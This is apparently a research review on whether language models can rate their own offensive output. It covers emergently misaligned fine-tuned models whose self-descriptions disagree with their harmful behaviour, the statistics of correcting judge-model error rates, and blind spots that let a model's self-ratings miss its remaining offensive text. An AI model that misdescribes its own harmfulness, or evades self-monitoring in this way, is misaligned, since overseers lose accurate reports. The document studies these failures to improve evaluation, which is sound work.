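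### Which reply is yours?

In another task, each version received descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose which one it resembled more. The versions trained on financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when these three answered each question ten times, at least one reply was harmful for 65% of the questions with the insecure-code version, 97% with the security version and 92% with the legal version.

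Each version was also shown its own reply to a question next to a substitute and asked to choose the one it would be more likely to write. The financial, sports and medical versions picked their own reply 99%, 93% and 88% of the time when it was harmful, but only about half the time or less when it was harmless. The insecure-code, security and legal versions showed the opposite pattern. The insecure-code version, for example, picked its own reply 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful.

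The original Qwen wrote every substitute to be the opposite of the real reply, so a harmful reply always appeared with a harmless substitute and vice versa. Because a model could choose by harmfulness alone, without recognising its own text, these figures don't establish that some models recognise their harmful text and others disown it.

A repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B gives a full set of figures:

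| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Picked its own harmful replies | Picked its own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The security version picked its own reply 71% of the time when that reply was harmless, and the harmless substitute 70% of the time when its own reply was harmful. It chose the harmless text about as often whether or not it had written it, so the task measured which kind of text fits the model's description of itself.

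The financial version of Qwen picked its own harmful replies almost every time but less consistently chose a harmful substitute over its own harmless reply, so harmfulness alone doesn't explain its choices. It may have recognised some of its own text, or the substitutes may have been unlike anything it would write, since their prompt asked for a "blunt, harmful, unfiltered stance". There is too little Llama data to resolve this, because the first three percentages in the last column come from only about six to eight replies each.

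*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner test of whether a model recognises its own writing. The model saw two summaries of the same news article, one by itself and one by a Claude model, and had to pick its own. Neither summary was meant to be harmful, so the model couldn't use harmfulness as a clue. After fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B performed at about chance level in all but one combination of model and training data.

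The researchers also asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. GPT-4.1 still identified itself correctly after training on insecure code, but it too had become worse at recognising its own summaries. So a model that can say correctly who it is can't be assumed to recognise its own text.

### Self-descriptions before and after repair

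Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

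At each stage, the models responded ten times to each of 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes, offensive jokes or harmful advice. An unmodified GPT-4.1 scored the replies for harmfulness, and only the worst of the ten counted. The researchers had used Perspective API's toxicity scores earlier to choose the amount of trivia data, but did not use them for this measure. They chose 800 wrong answers because that amount had made GPT-4o's output the most toxic.

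The models also rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, without seeing any of their replies. The questions took four forms: a choice between two words, a number from 0 to 10, a statement to agree or disagree with, and an indirect test. In the indirect test, a prompt might state that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then ask an unrelated question. The language of the answer counted as the model's self-rating.

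The table compares measured harmfulness with the models' self-descriptions on the scale from harmless (0) to harmful (1). Before any fine-tuning, harmfulness was 0.07 or 0.08 and the self-descriptions were between 0 and 0.06.

| Model and data | Harmfulness after bad data | Self-description after bad data | Harmfulness after repair | Self-description after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
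| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

All six models described themselves as more harmful after the bad training. Across the 15 models (three original, six misaligned and six repaired), harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers could use self-descriptions as one warning sign alongside tests of behaviour.

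The models' self-descriptions were least reliable after the repair, when a developer would most want to know whether the problem was gone. In the nano model trained on trivia, harmfulness fell by less than a fifth, from 0.73 to 0.60, but self-described harmfulness fell by almost three quarters. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the table, is about 0.4 for the six repaired models and nearly 0.8 for the six misaligned ones, though six models are too few for a firm estimate. Part of the gap may come from counting only the worst of ten replies. If the repair made harmful replies rarer without making the worst ones milder, a lower self-description could be partly justified.

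The trivia results also have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge, which is that these models had learned to give wrong answers. If a model's usual answer to "harmless or harmful?" is "harmless", a habit of answering wrongly would change it to "harmful". Training on correct answers would then restore "harmless", even if the model still wrote abuse, which is roughly what happened with the nano model. Asking the models whether other, plainly harmless things are harmful would help to test this. The explanation doesn't work for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-descriptions generally shifted less.

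### What a self-rating requires

These experiments involve three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The first is judging a given text, as the Qwen versions did when they scored replies. The second is describing one's general tendencies without seeing any text, as in the tests with six scales. The third is recognising one's own text, as in the tests with news summaries.

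To rate how offensive its own text is, a model only needs the text in the prompt. It can judge whether the text demeans someone without knowing who wrote it or what else the writer tends to produce. ChatGPT didn't need to recognise its descriptions of nationalities as its own to rank them. Recognising its own text could even make a model's ratings worse if it led the model to favour that text.

A model would need to describe its own tendencies only if a developer asked it how offensive it usually is instead of having it rate texts. It can describe those tendencies inaccurately and still rate individual texts well. The security and legal versions of Qwen described themselves as aligned but often wrote harmful replies. This doesn't show that they would fail to identify the harm in a particular reply.

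Some direct evidence suggests that writing harmful text and judging it depend on different parts of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed at most about one in every 100,000 parameters, choosing those that contributed most to harmful replies. The models became much less able to produce such replies but could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A model could therefore learn to write abuse and still be able to recognise it. But the experiment removed harmful behaviour, and training that adds it may affect more of the model.

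Even if the judgement changes, a developer can have the original version of the model rate the new version's text. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant biases cancel out when comparing a model before and after a change. They don't cancel out in self-ratings, because the judge changes too. Suppose fine-tuning raises the average offensiveness of a model's texts from 1.5 to 2.5 and also makes its ratings one point milder. The average self-rating would stay at 1.5, but the original version's ratings would show the increase.

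### From fine-tuned models to ordinary ones

The percentages for deliberately misaligned models don't apply to ordinary chatbots. The two 2026 studies of self-description used training data chosen to cause misalignment, and ordinary data seldom has such a strong effect. Wang and colleagues found that text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rewarding models for cheating on real programming tasks made them more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Milder changes may still matter, since Kaplan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training.

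Ordinary models describe their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or give in to a user's objections. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have described a typical chatbot, and to have described it too favourably.

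In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found a correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and 151 people's ratings of their behaviour. For one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed much better with other models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). This is a reason for caution about the GPT-4.1 study, where self-descriptions tracked harm scores from another model.

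Some predictions about specific behaviour are much better. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Models whose stated confidence was generally reliable were nearly always right when they were highly confident. This task is closer to judging a given text than to describing a general tendency, because the model can see the request it is asked about.

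Ordinary models are also poor at recognising their own text when asked directly. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5, texts by all ten and asked which model had written each one. The models were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, several almost always answered no. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea".

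A model may process its own text differently even when it cannot identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a chatbot's next-word probabilities are more concentrated on a few options when the text in its prompt is its own. A model that denies having written a text could therefore still rate it differently from other text.

A change in a model's behaviour can also be harder to see when the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on medical advice with varying shares of harmful examples. With reasoning on, the models' answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked normal until 90% of the examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment didn't include self-ratings, but its results suggest testing a model's ratings with reasoning both on and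 off. Weckauff and colleagues asked for only a single digit, so their results may not apply to a model that reasons before it rates.

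## How accurate is a rate of offensive output that a model measures on itself?

Safety reports usually give a rate, such as the share of a model's outputs that are offensive, rather than ratings of single texts. A developer can estimate this rate by having a model label thousands of outputs and counting the ones it flags. But the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten even if the model labels 90% of the outputs correctly.

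### From flags to a rate

A judge flags offensive outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity and, by mistake, inoffensive ones at a rate equal to 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The true rate here is the share of outputs that people would label offensive, usually by majority vote.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are offensive and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.91. These values are close to those of GPT-5-mini in the hate-speech study by Becker and colleagues. For 10,000 outputs, the formula gives these counts:

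| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 100 | 92 |
| Inoffensive | 9,900 | 891 |
| Total | 10,000 | 983 |

The observed rate is 9.8%, almost ten times the true rate, although the judge labelled 91% of the outputs correctly. A model that never wrote anything offensive would still have an observed rate of 9.0%. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the observed rate would rise only to 10.7%.

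A lenient judge underestimates the rate. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 1, it flags 30 of the 100 offensive outputs and nothing else, so the observed rate is 0.3% instead of the true 1%. It labels 99.3% of the outputs correctly because nearly all of them are inoffensive, but it misses 70 of the 100 offensive ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the observed rate is too high and when it is too low. It is too high whenever the true rate is below

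(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For the first judge this is 0.09 / 0.17, or 53%, so the judge overestimates any rate of offensive output that a developer is likely to see. Rating more texts doesn't correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. In a simulation with 1,000 texts and a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, the usual 95% confidence interval around the observed rate almost never contained the true rate.

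A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. It gives (0.0983 + 0.91 − 1) / 0.83 = 1% for the first judge and 0.003 / 0.3 = 1% for the lenient judge.

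The correction is exact only if the error rates are exact, and when offences are rare, a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate by more than the true rate. If the developer thought that the first judge's specificity was 0.92 instead of 0.91, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 0.90 it would be −0.2%, which is impossible. If the lenient judge's specificity were really 0.995, it would flag 0.8% of the outputs, and a correction that assumed a specificity of 1 would turn this into 2.7%.

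### Error rates for the current model

People have to label some of the model's outputs to measure the judge's two error rates. The outputs they label offensive give its sensitivity, and the rest give its specificity. Reusing error rates measured on an older model's outputs would save this work, but a judge can make different mistakes on different models' outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much this can distort an estimate. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam-style biology questions, and two larger models judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the estimates of its lead.

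| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Both judges ranked the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made the error two to three times larger. The 95% confidence intervals for those corrected estimates excluded the true value, so a reader would have had no warning of the error. With separate error rates, the interval contained the true value, but for Mistral Large it ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

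This happens because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds of text equally often. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, including the error from using one model's rates for another.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before they compare corrected rates. But a small difference does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the J values were much closer and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

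These were judgements of correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to offensiveness. Self-rating is also harder because a new version of a model changes both the texts and the judge, so the developer has to measure both error rates again for each version. These measurements have to use the same prompt as the reported rate, because prompt design can shift the share of flagged texts by many percentage points.

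People and the judge should also work from the same instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers used a well-known collection of rated summaries. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later researchers gave models other definitions of fluency and other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and often showed them one summary at a time. If people and a judge answer different questions, the measured error rates include that difference as well as the judge's mistakes.

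When offensive outputs are rare, measuring a judge's sensitivity takes a large sample. If 1% of outputs are offensive, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If the judge flags seven of those ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

A targeted sample uses human labels more efficiently. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. People read 200 of the flagged outputs and find 120 offensive, which suggests 600 offensive outputs among the 1,000. They also read 2,000 of the 99,000 outputs that the judge passed and find four offensive, which suggests about 200 misses. The true rate would then be about 0.8% and the judge's sensitivity about 75%. But a count of four is compatible with anything from about 50 to 500 misses, so the sensitivity could be between 54% and 92%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the outputs that the judge passed, which a developer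 has the least reason to look at.

Prompts written to provoke insults yield offensive texts much faster than ordinary conversations do. But the insults may be more blatant, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

### Shared blind spots

When a model judges its own output, the offensive texts it fails to recognise may be the same ones it still writes. Suppose a model can recognise 80% of its offensive outputs, and training then removes 95% of those and none of the others. Training could have this effect if the developer uses the model's own ratings, or if the training draws on the same idea of offensiveness that the model uses as a judge. Assuming the model never flags an inoffensive text, the counts for 10,000 outputs are as follows.

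| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive outputs the model recognises | 800 | 40 |
| Offensive outputs it doesn't recognise | 200 | 200 |
| True rate | 10% | 2.4% |
| Self-rated rate | 8% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 17% |

The training cut the true rate to about a quarter of what it was, but it cut the self-rated rate to a twentieth, and the model now detects only one in six of its offensive outputs. Its sensitivity fell because the training removed the offensive outputs that were easiest to detect, even though the model still judges any given text as it did before. A developer who corrected the new self-rated rate with the old sensitivity would get 0.5%, about a fifth of the true rate.

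The 0.4% could equally come from a model that writes 40 offensive texts it recognises and only ten it doesn't, for a true rate of 0.5%. No further self-rating can distinguish the two models, because they differ only in texts that both rate as inoffensive.

Something similar happened in the ToxiChat study with a much simpler detector, a list of crude terms. DialoGPT, whose developers had filtered its training data, still insulted people, but mostly in words that weren't on the list.

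The mechanism is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and found that research on capability tests and research on safety training share the concern that a score can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain. They add that using models to evaluate models can increase this uncertainty unless human judgement or the outcome of a real task anchors the ratings.

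The size of the blind spot in present-day chatbots is an open question. A model can probably recognize some of the offensive text it writes. For example, self-rating works well when a user tricks a model into writing an insult that it would flag if asked. The experiment by Orgad and colleagues also suggests that writing and judging are partly separate.

A judge model from another company can catch some of the offensive texts that the first judge missed, but only if it misses different ones. Two judges that each miss 30% of offensive texts will both miss 9% if their misses are unrelated, but 30% if they overlook the same veiled insults. In the second case, their perfect agreement will make the results look reliable. Human readers can tell which case applies by reading a random sample of the texts that both judges passed.

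### A few human labels and many model scores

Developers can collect far more model scores than human labels, so statisticians have looked for ways to use both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a newer method, prediction-powered inference. The newer method measures the error in the judge's rate on a human-labelled sample, then subtracts that error from the judge's rate on all the outputs. It does not estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

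For example, a judge flags 9.8% of 100,000 outputs. People label a random 1,000 of them and call 12 offensive (1.2%), while the judge flags 103 of the same 1,000 (10.3%). The judge's rate is 9.1 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all the outputs is 9.8 − 9.1 = 0.7%.

A tuned version controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

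Setting λ = 1 gives the method just described, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. In the example, the human rate is 1.2% and the difference in brackets is −0.5 points. The value of λ that gives the most precise estimate depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

The next table compares the methods' approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.91. The margins were calculated from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues for 1,000 human labels and an unlimited number of model scores.

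| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.6 | ±2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 | ±1.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.6 | ±1.7 |

At a true rate of 30%, which might occur in a test with provocative prompts, using the model scores with the tuned method reduces the margin as much as nearly tripling the number of human labels would. At 1%, the scores contribute almost nothing, and two of the methods do worse than ignoring the scores, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the few real offences. The best λ is then only about 0.09.

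The lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and no false alarms, would be more useful here. At a true rate of 1%, it would reduce the margin of error from ±0.6 to ±0.5 percentage points, as much as adding about 40% more human labels would. When offensive outputs are rare, a judge that seldom raises a false alarm can improve the estimate more than one that catches nearly everything, as long as people also label a sample of the outputs.

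Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly from a random sample. By their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.915, the correction does better only when the true rate is between 13% and 87%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier test, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

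The methods also rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled texts resemble the texts to be rated, including in how many are offensive. Suppose people labelled outputs of an old version of the model, 2% of which were offensive, and the new version's true rate is 1%. The lenient judge flagged 0.6% of the old outputs, 1.4 points too few, and flags 0.3% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference adds the 1.4 points and estimates 1.7% instead of 1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, and if they have, it gives the correct 1%. Both assumptions are met if people label a random sample of the new version's outputs.

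Even then, a poor judge can distort the result. In the biology test by Fiedler, tuned prediction-powered inference ranked the better model first but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

An average rate can hide the worst outputs, which may matter most. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to measuring them.

Their method estimates figures such as the average toxicity of the worst quarter of a model's responses. Its formula has the same form as the tuned one. Suppose the worst quarter of a small trusted sample averages 0.40, and a cheap judge's scores put that average at 0.30 on the same sample and 0.33 on a much larger one. With a λ of 0.8, the estimate is 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.33 − 0.30) = 0.424.

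The researchers tested this on eight chatbots' responses to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2,000 responses per chatbot from 0 to 1, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B supplied a smaller number of trusted scores. Over 1,000 repetitions, the combined estimate ranked the chatbots more accurately than the trusted scores alone. It also had a consistently lower error for the one chatbot whose results the researchers show in detail. The method generally helped more for chatbots on which the two models' scores agreed more closely.

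No people rated toxicity in this experiment. It shows that a developer can estimate a large model's toxicity ratings with fewer resources, but if Llama 3.1 70B misses a kind of insult, the combined estimate will miss it too. Deng and colleagues did use human answers in a test on opinion surveys, combining 100 to 1,000 of them with 2,000 simulated by a model. The combination had a clear advantage until there were about 1,000 human answers.

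### Developers as their own graders

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published evaluations in which one of their models graded its own responses. The two most detailed concern political bias, which differs from offensiveness but is also a matter of judgement.

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 thinking graded responses by GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant and itself. The models answered about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic written from five political angles. The grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the older models.

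To check the grader, OpenAI wrote reference responses that illustrated the objectivity it wanted and compared the grader's scores with them while refining its instructions. This can reveal a grader that is too harsh on good answers, and even the reference responses did not score zero. The post reports no rate of agreement with human graders and no results from another company's grader. If GPT-5 thinking scored GPT-5 responses 30% too low, that alone would produce the reported improvement. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published check doesn't rule it out.

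OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. If this is the raw share of flagged responses, the rate formula implies that the grader wrongly flagged at most about one in 10,000 unbiased responses, since more false alarms would have raised the observed rate. The formula doesn't limit the share of biased responses that the grader missed. The true rate would be at most about 0.011% with a sensitivity of 0.9, but could be 0.1% with a sensitivity of 0.1.

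In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself. Each model received 1,350 pairs of requests that approached a topic from opposite political sides, and the grader judged whether the model had treated both sides with equal care. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader scored two competitors slightly above itself, which is evidence against strong self-preference. Without human labels, however, the correct order is unknown.

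Anthropic also used other models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 in 92% of cases, and with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%, on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other in only 85% of cases. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but these figures don't measure how often the models agreed with people.

Much of the 92% agreement could also be due to chance, because most pairs passed. The six scores average 89.5%. If both graders passed that share of pairs, they would agree 81% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57.

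Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on a sample of 250 prompts, the graders' even-handedness ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response politely avoided the request or one side got a more persuasive answer, while Claude failed such pairs. The graders were applying different standards, and only people could decide which one fits what users mean by fairness.

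A second criterion was whether a response mentions opposing views. Anthropic lowered the probability needed to count Claude's answer as a yes from 0.5 to 0.1, so that Claude's verdicts would better match GPT-5's. The two models' agreement on this criterion is therefore partly a result of that adjustment and is not independent confirmation.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover offensive output more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, so a developer's own tests can show its newest model doing worse than earlier ones. The card also has sections on self-recognition bias and on possible blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour.

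Some of the error rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) come from difficult conversations, which OpenAI selected because its existing models had not yet handled them well. OpenAI notes in the card that these rates don't represent ordinary use. The selection alone could also make a newer model look better than earlier ones.

The other is a forecast for ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It warns in the card that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

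OpenAI tested whether the simulation could reproduce GPT-5.5's actual rates, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This shows that the simulated conversations resemble real ones. It is little evidence that the labels are accurate, because a labeller that overlooks veiled insults would presumably do so in both kinds of conversation.

OpenAI also compares the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel out. Sexual content that OpenAI's rules forbid rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or from 50 to 70 per 100,000, an increase of 40%. False alarms that were equally common for both models would make the percentage increase look smaller than it is. If each model had 25 false alarms per 100,000 replies, real violations would have risen from 25 to 45, or by 80%. The comparison fails if the labeller makes different mistakes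 on the two models' replies.

People could quickly check the replies flagged as harassment, since there are fewer than nine in every 100,000. The replies that the labeller passed are much harder to check. If one in 10,000 of those were harassment, the true rate would be about 10 per 100,000 even if every flagged reply were a false alarm, and that is more than the forecast. People would have to read about 30,000 passed replies to have a 95% chance of finding even one that was harassment.
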